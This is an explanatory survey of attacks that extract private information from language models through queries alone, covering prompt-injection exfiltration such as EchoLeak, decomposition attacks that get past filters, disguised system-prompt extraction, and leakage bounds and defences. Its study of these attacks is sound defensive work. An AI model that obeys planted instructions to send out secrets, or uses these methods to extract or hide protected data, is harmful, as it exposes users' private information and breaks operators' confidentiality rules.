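# Jailbreak-to-inference attacks: extracting private information from language models through queries alone

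## What the attack is and why it needs no outbound channel

In a jailbreak-to-inference attack, an attacker tries to recover private information from a language model using only the messages he sends and the replies he receives. The attacker may be a customer using a company's support chatbot, or a stranger writing to an assistant that answers somebody's email. The operator has usually told the model not to reveal the information, and the model usually refuses a plain request for it. The attacker can succeed either by getting past the refusal or by working out the secret from answers that look harmless.

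The weakness comes from the way these systems produce text. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. What it writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that store what the model learned from its training data. The context is all the text the model is given when it answers: the operator's instructions (the system prompt, which users do not normally see), the conversation so far, documents fetched by the surrounding software, and notes saved from earlier sessions.

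Developers then add refusal training, which rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as a request for someone's home address, until it declines most requests of that kind. This training changes what the model tends to write but does not remove the information, and a secret in the context can still influence every reply, including the refusals.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the software joins system instructions, user requests and tool outputs into one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the network's architecture keeps the parts separate. The model therefore processes a confidentiality rule in the system prompt as text, together with the user's input.

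Attackers exploit this through jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are easy to confuse. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines a jailbreak as any method of getting a model to produce output that it is meant to withhold. A prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. Hofer and colleagues separate the two by the attacker's aim and position. In their account, the jailbreaker wants prohibited content and is typically the user, while the author of an indirect prompt injection takes no part in the conversation and waits for the model to fetch his text. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* uses the term more loosely, for any malicious prompt that makes a model ignore its original instructions, whoever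 typed it, so a single attack can be called both.

### Where the secret sits and who may ask

Private information can reach a model by several routes, and who is allowed to query the model depends on the route.

| Where the secret sits | What it may contain | Who may ordinarily query the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Personal details or documents memorised in training | Anyone with an account, for a public model; staff or customers, for a model tuned on a company's files |
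| System prompt | The operator's rules, descriptions of tools, sometimes a password or access key | Every user of the operator's product |
| Retrieved documents | Files, emails and database records fetched to answer a question | Employees or customers, often with different rights to the underlying files |
| Stored memory | Facts saved from a user's earlier conversations | That user, and his correspondents once the assistant writes to them on his behalf |
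| Reasoning trace | Working text written before the answer, which may repeat anything in the context | The same people as the model itself, though some providers hide or summarise the trace |

In every row, more people can be allowed to query the model than are allowed to see the private information. Stored memory is the clearest example. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that assistants keep credentials and personal identifiers in memory files, which become part of the context, and routinely send their output to third parties in emails and text messages.

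Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, can describe what goes wrong. It holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of its setting, rather than on whether it is secret. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms. A doctor may share a diagnosis with a pharmacist, for example, but the pharmacist may not pass it to the patient's employer. Similarly, an assistant may use the diagnosis to book appointments, but it breaches privacy if it lets a colleague learn of it while arranging a lunch. Because the assistant has a legitimate use for the diagnosis, the operator cannot protect it by simply forbidding the model to use it.

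### Exfiltration and query attacks, step by step

Most published work on data theft through language models concerns exfiltration, in which data leaves a system for an attacker who would not otherwise see it. The programmer Simon Willison's *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects many cases, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, the software retrieves that email into the context along with private material. The model follows the planted instructions, picks out something sensitive and writes it into the address of a link or an image. The attacker gets the data only when the employee's software sends a request to that address, which leads to a server he controls.

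That last step needs an outbound channel, meaning any route, other than the reply, by which a system can send data to an outsider. Attackers usually use web requests, because many chat programs load images automatically. MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering* describes how such a request carries the data without a click from the user. A public post can also serve as the channel. In an attack Willison records on GitHub's tools for AI agents, planted text led the agent to list a user's private projects in a public proposal for a code change.

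Willison calls the conditions for such an attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The theft fails if any one is missing. Defenders have mostly focused on the third. Microsoft had already limited which addresses Copilot's links could point to, but Aim Labs found link formats that the filter missed.

In a jailbreak-to-inference attack, or query attack for short, the attacker is the person querying the model. The software puts his question in the same context as the secret, the model writes a reply, and the software delivers it to him. If one answer is not enough, he uses it to choose his next question. He doesn't need to plant text in advance or get a victim to open a page. His question is the untrusted content and the model's answer is the external communication, so an operator can't remove either without disabling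 the chatbot.

Fairoze and colleagues state this threat model as a game. The hidden context is *c*, and φ is a yes-or-no property of it, such as whether the user has a certain illness. In each of *k* rounds, the attacker chooses a prompt *pᵢ* from an allowed set and receives a reply *rᵢ* drawn from *M*(*pᵢ*, *c*), the model *M*'s distribution over possible replies. After the last round, he guesses φ(*c*) and wins if he is right. The distribution of replies only has to differ between contexts where the property holds and contexts where it does not, so no reply needs to mention the illness.

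The attacker in this game has black-box access, so he sees the text of the replies but not the model's weights or token probabilities. He can partly make up for this if he knows which commercial model the victim uses. He can then query the same model on his own account, fill its context with made-up secrets and study how the replies change. Only the model's provider could observe these tests. According to Fairoze and colleagues, the attacker then needs only the ability to correspond with the victim's assistant.

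### What a list of permitted destinations can stop

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, show how much an operator gains by controlling where an agent can send data, and their set-up also makes the limits of that gain easy to see. They built a mock agent that summarises web pages and gave it a fake secret token, with a policy that allowed it to send the token only to one trusted host. The agent could call a tool that appeared to post data to the internet but only recorded what it received. The attacker controlled only the text of the web page. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the agent kept the token secret when it read a clean page and leaked it when it read the poisoned one.

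Openly worded attacks did badly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked nothing under ten kinds of them, with 20 trials of each. Rahman and Kim then rewrote one of these requests so that sending the token looked like a routine technical step. Across eight versions, including the original, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40 percent of trials, and on two of the versions it leaked every time. In a separate run, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 31.9 percent of trials with the confidentiality policy in place and 38.1 percent without it, a difference small enough to be noise. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model had mistaken the planted text for part of its job, rather than being talked out of a refusal.

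One of the defences that held was a list of permitted destinations. The software checks the destination host of each outgoing call and blocks the call unless that host is on the list. Because it never reads the contents, rewording the request or disguising the token makes no difference, and every attempt in the study to send the token to an unlisted host failed. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that this result follows from the defence's design and is not an experimental discovery. The defence also requires the operator to name every legitimate destination in advance, and their experiment could not measure how often real deployments allow that.

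The list of permitted hosts cannot stop a query attack, because the model makes no outgoing call to check against it. The secret leaves in the reply, which the system exists to deliver. Extending the list to cover replies would not help, because it would have to include every customer of a public chatbot, or everyone whose messages an email assistant may answer, and the attacker is already in that group.

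The code that Rahman and Kim wrote for a different defence supports this. They count it as a leak if the token appears in the agent's reply as well as if it goes to the wrong host, because the policy forbade the agent to reveal it even to its own user. Their guard on outgoing calls checks the destination, but for replies they had to add a rule that searches the text for the token and blanks it out, which works only if the rule recognises the token. When they had the model write the token in altered forms inside outgoing calls, a guard that searched for the exact string reduced leaks only from 56.7 to 50.0 percent. An improved guard that reversed the alterations they had anticipated stopped all of those leaks, but it missed a third of the attempts that used other alterations. They ran these tests on outgoing calls, not replies, but a search for a known string would miss altered tokens in replies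 for the same reason.

Products can leak less than the bare model. Rahman and Kim also tried planted pages on the ChatGPT product, counting a leak whenever the token appeared in the reply, and saw none in 48 valid trials. They could not tell what had prevented leaks, but one possible reason they list is that leakage through the reply alone may be the easiest kind to filter. The user in those trials was honest and wanted a summary, so the trials leave open how the product would respond to someone who questions it repeatedly and adapts to its answers.

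### Stating the secret and giving it away

A query attack can succeed in two ways, which call for different defences. In the first, the attacker uses a jailbreak to get the model to state the secret, whole or in pieces, in plain words or in a form the attacker can decode. Because the secret is in the reply, a good enough filter could in principle find it.

In the other, the attacker infers a secret that the model never states. Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss its owner's health but will suggest meeting times. Someone who asks for an afternoon slot every week for two months may notice that Tuesdays are never free, that the assistant avoids early starts on Wednesdays, and that the pattern began in March. These replies together reveal a good deal about a course of treatment, but a filter that examines one reply at a time can't detect the leak because each reply is acceptable on its own.

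The clues can be too subtle for a human reader to spot. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number but answered unrelated requests. A small decoder trained on such answers recovered two-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without error, so a refusal doesn't prove that nothing has leaked. The result doesn't show what a casual stranger could do, because the secrets were very small and the attackers had trained their decoder on each model beforehand.

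### Names and catalogues

Researchers have not settled on terms for these attacks. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks (2024)* introduced "inferential adversaries", attackers whose success depends on what they learn from replies, not on whether any single reply breaks a rule. Fairoze and colleagues use the terms "inadvertent context leakage" and "predicate inference". *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks (2025)* uses the similar phrase "prompt inference" for a different setting, in which an attacker reconstructs a user's prompt inside a system that spreads the model's computation over several machines.

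The catalogues that security teams use divide the subject differently again. In MITRE's full catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), the entry "Exfiltration via AI Inference API" covers attackers who use ordinary query access to learn about a model's training data or to copy the model itself. MITRE therefore uses "exfiltration" even for attacks in which data leaves only through the model's replies, a usage to watch for when moving between the catalogue and the research literature. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* is closer to the query attack as a whole. It covers attackers who craft prompts that make a model disclose sensitive information from its training data, connected sources, or other users. MITRE gives system prompts their own entry, *Extract LLM System Prompt*, because they can be valuable intellectual property.

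OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, revised its ten leading risks for language-model applications on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection stayed first and sensitive information disclosure came second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The magazine describes the second risk as exposure of confidential data "through an unauthorized channel", which fits a query attack awkwardly because the attacker gets the data through an authorised channel. Hidden context exposure ranks eighth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, explains that this category replaces an older one limited to system prompts and covers context that an attacker has "extracted, inferred, or reconstructed".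 The guide advises developers to assume that users can discover anything in the context.

OWASP found that practitioners' concern about sensitive information disclosure closely matches the record of real incidents, whereas prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if the ranking were based only on incidents. This is some evidence that disclosure through replies happens outside laboratories. It is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because in the typical case the magazine describes, a user enters sensitive data by accident and the model repeats it to someone else.

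## Theory of how much replies reveal and how many queries an attacker needs

Researchers worked out much of the mathematics of query attacks on statistical databases decades before language models existed. A statistical database, such as a census or a hospital's research records, answers questions about groups of people but should reveal nothing about any one of them. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, explain that this is hard because even a harmless-looking average contains traces of the records behind it, and someone who compares enough statistics can deduce information about one person.

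### How permitted answers combine

The obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how little this helps. Their example is an imaginary college with 12 employees, among them Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The database adds up salaries for any group that a user describes, but it refuses if the group has fewer than two members or more than ten. (Without the upper limit, a user could subtract the total for everyone except Dodd from the total for everyone.)

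A question about female computer science professors therefore gets no answer. The attacker instead asks for the total salary of all women ($90,000) and of all women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). These groups have five and four members, so the database answers both questions. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

This attack needs a new pair of groups for each victim. Denning and colleagues also describe a "general tracker", a single group that works against everyone in the database. In the college, the group of all men can serve as the tracker. The attacker adds the men's total to the women's and gets $194,000. He then asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and of everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Together, those two answers count Dodd twice and everybody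 else once, so subtracting $194,000 from their sum leaves her salary, $15,000.

If a database has *n* records and refuses queries about groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*, any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members can serve as a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that almost every database has one, and they argue that an attacker can usually find it by guessing. The operator can rule out general trackers only by setting *k* above *n*/4, and even then an attacker can use a pair of groups together as a tracker until *k* exceeds *n*/3. Restrictions this severe make the database useless to statisticians and still don't secure it.

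The tracker depends on exact answers, so an operator might add random errors to them. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that small errors are not enough to protect the data. Their attacker asks for counts over many overlapping groups, then searches for a set of records whose counts are close to all the answers he received. Any set that differs much from the real records will miss some answers by more than the errors can explain. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this can recover secret information about nearly everyone in the data from a modestly large number of simple queries. The discovery led directly to differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one person's data can change a system's outputs.

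In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim restate the result as a limit on queries. Unless the total number of queries grows more slowly than the database, the operator has to add so much noise that the answers become almost useless. To protect people and still give useful answers, the operator therefore has to limit queries as well as add noise.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that judges each question separately. But the database attacker can simply subtract because he knows exactly how every answer depends on the records, whereas nobody has written down how a language model's replies depend on a secret in its context. The theory for language models therefore has to use probabilities. For the same reason, Fairoze and colleagues had to train a decoder on each model first. They also had to know how many digits the secret had, because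 the decoder always produces a fixed number of digits.

### From forbidden replies to changed beliefs

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of attacker by how it measures their success. A "security adversary" scores one if the model gives a reply that is forbidden for that prompt, and zero otherwise. The model is secure only if no prompt ever produces a forbidden reply. Most jailbreak tests work this way. An inferential adversary's score is how much the replies increase his confidence in the right answer.

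To measure his gain, Glukhov and colleagues compare the probability that the attacker gives the right answer before and after the conversation:

leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of four clinics a patient attends. He begins with no idea, so his belief in the right one is 0.25, and the replies raise it to 0.9. The ratio is 3.6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.28. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), or about 1.66 bits.

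Multiplying by the final belief keeps the measured leakage low when an attacker is still likely to guess wrong. If one attacker's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.009, both have grown ninefold, so the logarithm alone gives 2.2 nats for each. But the second attacker will still almost certainly guess wrong. After the multiplication, the leakage is 1.98 nats for the first attacker and 0.02 for the second.

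The formula counts only answers that the operator has declared impermissible. This suits dangerous knowledge, where it doesn't matter if the attacker comes to believe in a recipe that doesn't work, but it suits privacy less well, because ruling something out can also do harm. Denning and colleagues had earlier used the term "negative compromise" for learning that a confidential value is *not* in someone's record. An operator can account for this by declaring every possible value of the secret impermissible.

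Glukhov and colleagues tested their idea with multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, 35 on biology and 64 on chemistry. A safety classifier had flagged all of them as unsafe. The target was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its input and output, and two much smaller models served as attackers. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a decomposition attack, the attacking model asks the target six innocuous questions about parts of the problem and combines the answers. They compared this with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt to try to get the target to answer the forbidden question itself.

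| Attacking model | Method | Mean leakage, biology | Mean leakage, chemistry | Filter warnings per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition extracted more than PAIR in all four comparisons and set off fewer warnings. Three of the four differences are statistically significant, but the one for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.317). Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because its prompt has to get past the filters and still ask the forbidden question clearly, whereas every answer to a harmless question adds some information. They left out questions that the attacking model could already answer with near certainty.

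None of these questions involved private data, and the result probably applies to some secrets better than others. A dangerous fact about chemistry follows from many harmless facts that the model will explain. A diagnosis is similar, since a person's appointments, diet and travel plans are all evidence of it. A random access code has no such links to other facts, so the model can reveal it only through the code's effect on the model's replies, which a test of textbook knowledge doesn't measure.

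### Measuring leakage in bits

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a secret with *K* equally likely values has log₂ *K* bits. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and so 13.3 bits. The mutual information between the secret *T* and a reply *Z* is the average amount by which reading the reply lowers that uncertainty:

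*I*(*Z*; *T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the entropy of the secret before the reply, and *H*(*T* | *Z*) is the average entropy afterwards. If the model draws its replies from the same distribution whatever the secret is, the mutual information is zero and no attacker can learn anything. If the reply always states the secret, the mutual information equals *H*(*T*). When an operator treats every value of the secret as impermissible, the average of Glukhov and colleagues' measure equals the mutual information.

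Because mutual information is an average, it can mislead anyone who applies it to a single conversation. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives the example of a secret that is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. A program prints *a* if the secret is 00 and *b* otherwise. The attacker starts with only 0.67 bits of uncertainty because he is fairly confident that the secret is 00. If he sees *b*, he knows the first digit is 1, but 10 and 11 are equally likely, so he now has a full bit of uncertainty. Subtracting this from his initial uncertainty gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, even though he has learned one of the secret's two digits.

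Averaged over both outputs, the same program leaks 0.54 bits, since *a* appears in seven runs out of eight and identifies the secret. The average works well for an operator deciding whether to deploy a system, but a monitor deciding mid-conversation whether to cut a user off needs a measure for the single run. Soares and colleagues propose one that separates the attacker's belief, which guides his guess, from the best available knowledge of the secret, against which they score the guess. The formula from *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* also gives a positive value in this example, because it measures the change in belief in the true value, which rises from 1/16 to 1/2.

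### A minimum number of queries

If each reply carries only a little information, the attacker needs many of them. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a lower bound. For a secret with *K* equally likely values, replies that carry *I* bits each, and an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong, the number of queries *N* must satisfy

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

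The bound comes from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. The attacker has log₂ *K* bits to find. The replies must supply these bits, minus those he can leave unfound because he tolerates errors, and minus one bit for slack in the inequality.

For a four-digit code and a 10 percent chance of error, the numerator of the bound is 0.9 × 13.3 − 1, or about 10.96 bits. At 0.1 bit per reply, the attacker needs at least 110 queries. If he could choose yes-or-no questions and always get correct answers, he would need 14, because 13 answers can distinguish only 8,192 of the 10,000 codes and would let him succeed at most 82 percent of the time. The bound for one bit per reply is 11, so the number of queries an attacker actually needs can be higher than the bound.

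| What each reply conveys about the code | Bits per reply | Minimum from the bound | Queries needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 13.3 | 1 | 1 |
| A perfect yes or no to a question the attacker chooses | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| The whole code in one reply out of 133, at random, and otherwise nothing | 0.1 | 110 | About 305 |
| Whether one guessed code is right | 0.0015 | About 7,440 | About 9,000 |

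The model that reveals the code once in 133 replies leaks little on average, yet about a tenth of attackers would have the code within 14 queries. If an operator capped conversations at 100 messages because of the 110-query minimum, roughly half of the people who tried would still get the code. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to an attacker who wants to succeed nine times out of ten.

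The value of *I* is the weak point in practice. The attacker chooses his prompts, so the operator has to use the value for the most revealing prompt, not a typical one. If a single jailbreak makes the model print the code, that prompt leaks 13.3 bits and the minimum is one query, however little the others leak.

The derivation also assumes that the replies are independent of one another once the secret is fixed, but in a real conversation they often aren't. Early replies may contain nothing about the secret but still help the attacker phrase a request that gets it. Dependence can also hinder the attacker, for instance when the model gives the same answer to a repeated question and the attacker learns nothing new.

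### Where the general bound fails

Kaneko and Baldwin give more prominence to a simpler formula, *N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*, which they claim holds for secrets of any kind. It is wrong as a general lower bound. For example, if a secret has two equally likely values, such as whether a patient has a certain illness, and the model always answers truthfully, each reply carries one bit. For an attacker who tolerates a 1 percent chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 100, or about 6.6, which means at least seven queries. But a single query reveals the secret with no chance of error.

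Near the end of the proof, Kaneko and Baldwin set log₂(1/ε) as the most uncertainty the attacker may have left. They then wrongly infer that the attacker must collect that much information.

The formula is still a useful rough guide when replies are noisy. If each reply is only slightly more likely under one value of the secret than under the other, the attacker has to combine many replies. He can keep a running tally of how strongly the replies favour each value and stop once it favours one value strongly enough. The number of queries he needs then grows with log(1/ε) and shrinks as the leakage rises. The formula also holds for secrets with enough possible values, because there it follows from the bound for *K* values, but it is weaker than that bound. For the four-digit code at 0.1 bit per reply, it gives 34 queries, while the bound for *K* values gives 110.

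### Experiments on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the predicted relationship on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three models from the OLMo 2 family and two from Llama 4. Their attacks tried to extract a hidden system prompt, obtain harmful output, or recover text that the researchers had trained a model to forget. An attack on a hidden prompt or forgotten text succeeded if the recovered text closely overlapped the original. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

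Kaneko and Baldwin varied what the attacker could see. With the answers alone, the attacker needed about a thousand queries. Token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and the full reasoning trace cut it to a few dozen. These are round numbers, and elsewhere in the paper Kaneko and Baldwin put the combined gain from probabilities and reasoning at only about a factor of ten. Still, both clearly reduce the number of queries needed, which matters to providers because they decide whether customers see token probabilities or reasoning traces. An attacker with black-box access can benefit only from the reasoning.

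The theory predicts a slope of −1 on a log-log plot of the number of queries against the leakage, which means that doubling the leakage halves the queries. For attacks that adapted to the model's replies, the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. Attacks that only reworded the same request, without using the replies, took far more queries, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

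Kaneko and Baldwin state that none of the seven adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1 (all p > 0.05). This is wrong, because their table gives p = 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The error matters little, since the table lists the smallest p-value from each model's separate tasks, and with that many tests one value slightly below 0.05 is unsurprising. DeepSeek-R1's average slope was −1.03, very close to the predicted −1.

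A more serious problem is that the experiments used a small neural network to estimate how much the visible signal reveals about whether an attack succeeded, not about the contents of the hidden text. A success label holds at most one bit, while a system prompt can hold hundreds. The experiments are therefore good evidence that attackers need fewer queries when they see more, but only indirect evidence for the formula with *K* secrets. Also, GCG, one of the two adaptive methods, normally requires access to the model's weights, which a customer of a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

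Kaneko and Baldwin also found that making the models' word choices less random reduced leakage and increased the number of queries needed. A language model's varied answers all come from the same weights and context, and they suggest that greater variety exposes more of what the model holds. In the database results, randomness protects people instead, but there the operator adds random errors that are unrelated to the records.

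### Limiting information instead of wording

If the attacker's gain is information, a defence could limit that information directly, which Glukhov and colleagues call information censorship. The operator sets a leakage budget, and the defence must keep the expected leakage within it for every possible set of *k* queries and every attacker in an assumed range.

They show how one such defence could adapt randomised response, a survey technique for getting honest answers about embarrassing subjects. Each person randomises their answer in a known way, so no single answer is conclusive. In the version for language models, the software passes on the model's reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns an empty message. It sets *t* to the budget for one query divided by the largest leakage any single reply could cause.

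Suppose the most revealing reply leaks 0.5 bits and the operator allows 0.05 bits per query. Then *t* is 0.1, and the software returns an empty message in place of nine replies out of ten. It does this at random, so the empty messages reveal nothing, unlike the model's own refusals. But the limit applies only to the average, so one reply in ten still leaks as much as it would have without the limit.

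Leakage then adds up over the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues proved that the total leakage from *k* queries is at most *k* times the budget for one query, plus a term for any dependence between the replies. Ignoring that term, ten queries in the example can leak up to 0.5 bits, as much as one uncensored reply. This makes sense because someone who asks the same question ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one real answer. To limit ten queries to 0.05 bits in total, the operator would have to cut *t* to 0.01. The operator can't solve this by checking for repetition within a conversation, because the attacker can open a new one for each question.

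If empty messages are worthless to honest users, this protection reduces the model's expected usefulness to them to exactly *t* times its original value. At *t* = 0.01, a customer would get an average of one non-empty reply for every hundred questions.

That figure applies only to randomised response, and another defence might do better. Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit for every defence that keeps a single query within the budget. From one reply, an honest user can learn at most the sum of the budget, the information he wants that the answer to the forbidden question would not settle, and the information the reply reveals about permissible answers to that question. A censored model can therefore remain useful on unrelated subjects, but its usefulness has to fall as the user's question gets closer to the secret. This is a problem for an assistant that must keep its owner's medical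 treatment secret while booking appointments around it.

### What the attacker already believes

All these guarantees depend on what the attacker knew beforehand. A stranger learns very little from a reply that offers any afternoon except Tuesday, but a colleague who knows that the local cancer clinic sees patients on Tuesday afternoons may learn a great deal. Information censorship covers only the prior beliefs in the range the operator assumed, so it guarantees nothing against the colleague if the operator left his beliefs out.

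*Self-Defense* (2024), a paper on measuring information leaks, distinguishes between an attacker succeeding because the secret was easy to guess, like a weak password, and succeeding because the system leaked it. Only the leak is a fault in the system. A bound on the system's "capacity" limits the leakage whatever the attacker believed at the start, so the operator would not have to list every kind of attacker. The operator would still need to know how the replies depend on the secret, and can only estimate this for a language model.

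The operator also has to find the worst case by searching over all prompts, all the assumed beliefs and all combinations of *k* queries. A list of only 1,000 prompts gives 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five, and an attacker can write far more than 1,000 prompts. Glukhov and colleagues avoid searching through combinations by limiting each query separately and adding up the results, but they still need the single most revealing prompt to set *t*. Testing can find only the most revealing prompt that anyone has tried. If the operator believes that no reply leaks more than 0.5 bits, and an attacker finds a prompt that leaks 2 bits, the software still passes on one reply in ten, so the expected leakage per query is 0.2 bits, four times the budget.

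## Experiments in which the model is led to state a secret

Researchers can only look for the most revealing prompt by trial and error, and their experiments share a design. They place a chosen secret in the model's context or in a data store it can search, question the model as an outsider would, and compare its replies with the secret. Because they know the secret, they can report exactly how often an attack worked.

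The success rate holds only for the secrets and instructions the researchers chose. A model that repeats a paragraph of instructions on request may still refuse to give out a bank account number. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since another attacker may find better wording. The researchers must also decide how closely a reply has to match the original to count as a success. One wrong character makes an access key useless, but a competitor could learn a lot from a loose paraphrase of a system prompt.

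### System prompts

System prompts were an early target. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), Perez and Ribeiro first studied prompt leaking as one goal of prompt injection. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito then measured it systematically in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). They took 853 test prompts from three collections: machine-written instructions, user messages from shared ChatGPT conversations, and descriptions of roles such as a food critic. They gave each prompt to 11 models as the secret.

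The attack consisted of 105 requests for the text the model had been given. Five were handwritten, and the rest were paraphrases by GPT-4. Each request opened a new conversation, so the attacker could not build on earlier replies. To save money, the attack on GPT-4 itself used only the best 15 requests. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

Zhang and colleagues counted success in two ways. The strict measure required every sentence of the prompt to appear in the attacker's guess. The looser one required the guess to contain at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens in the right order, with other words allowed between them.

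| Model | Every sentence recovered | At least 90% of the tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

These models had no instruction to keep the prompt secret, so the rates show how readily a model repeats its context when asked but provide little evidence of how well it follows a confidentiality rule.

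Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models leak more, but the correlation they report (0.28 across 11 models) could easily be chance. Their test of a filter is more persuasive. The filter returned an empty reply whenever the model's text shared five consecutive words with the prompt, which completely stopped plain requests from working on the three models they tried. They then asked for the prompt in a disguised form that they could decode afterwards. Alpaca 7B, the smallest of the three, almost never produced the disguised form correctly, so the filter still worked. Llama 2 Chat 70B followed the instructions well enough to reveal between 68 and 80 percent of the prompts, depending on the collection.

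A recovered prompt can also help an attacker find out which model a product uses. He runs the prompt on several candidate models and picks the one whose answers most resemble the product's. With six candidates, this method identified the right model for 43 of 60 test services; guessing would have identified about ten. The attacker needs to know the model if he wants to practise on his own copy of it, as in the decoder experiments of Fairoze and colleagues.

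### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Outside an experiment, the attacker has no original system prompt to compare the reply with. Language models can easily write plausible system prompts, so a convincing reply may be entirely made up.

Zhang and colleagues judged whether an extracted prompt was real by comparing the replies to many different requests. The replies tend to use the same words when the model copies text from its context, and to vary when it makes the text up. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions with known originals to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contained, based on the other extractions of the same prompt. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest estimate. When that estimate was at least 90 percent, the extraction was correct more than nine times in ten, except for Alpaca 7B, where it was correct about eight times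 in ten.

In a later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, for which a version of the system prompt was already public. The prompt they extracted on 13 March 2024 closely matched the public text of 4 March, but it lacked three sentences and had one extra. Extractions through several languages had the same differences. They think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

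That is plausible, but it means a mismatch with a published prompt does not prove an extraction wrong. The published prompt may also be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared an official prompt with the matching leaked one and found that the official text was much shorter.

Even a researcher who has the true prompt can misjudge an extraction, because common measures of similarity count shared words. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A guess that tells the agent to *refuse* to do each of these things scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, while a guess that describes the task correctly in different words scores 27. The first guess would also pass the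 looser test of Zhang and colleagues, since it contains about 95 percent of the original words in order.

Li and colleagues also tested an earlier attack on 150 prompts, from personas of about 100 tokens to recent commercial prompts of more than 4,000 tokens that describe tools, procedures and safety rules. The extractions became less accurate as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and less accurate still when the software showed the attacker only the final answer. Their own attack first recovers the outline of the prompt and then works through its sections. It improved accuracy by about 12 percent on average over earlier methods, both on a GPT-4o chatbot and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers.

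### Commercial models with unknown prompts

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used a coding agent to carry out the attacks. They gave it a fixed set of 28 tactics, half of them single messages and half multi-turn conversations. The agent had 20 attempts per model. After each one, it recorded the result and chose the next tactic, favouring those that had worked on that model and those it had rarely tried.

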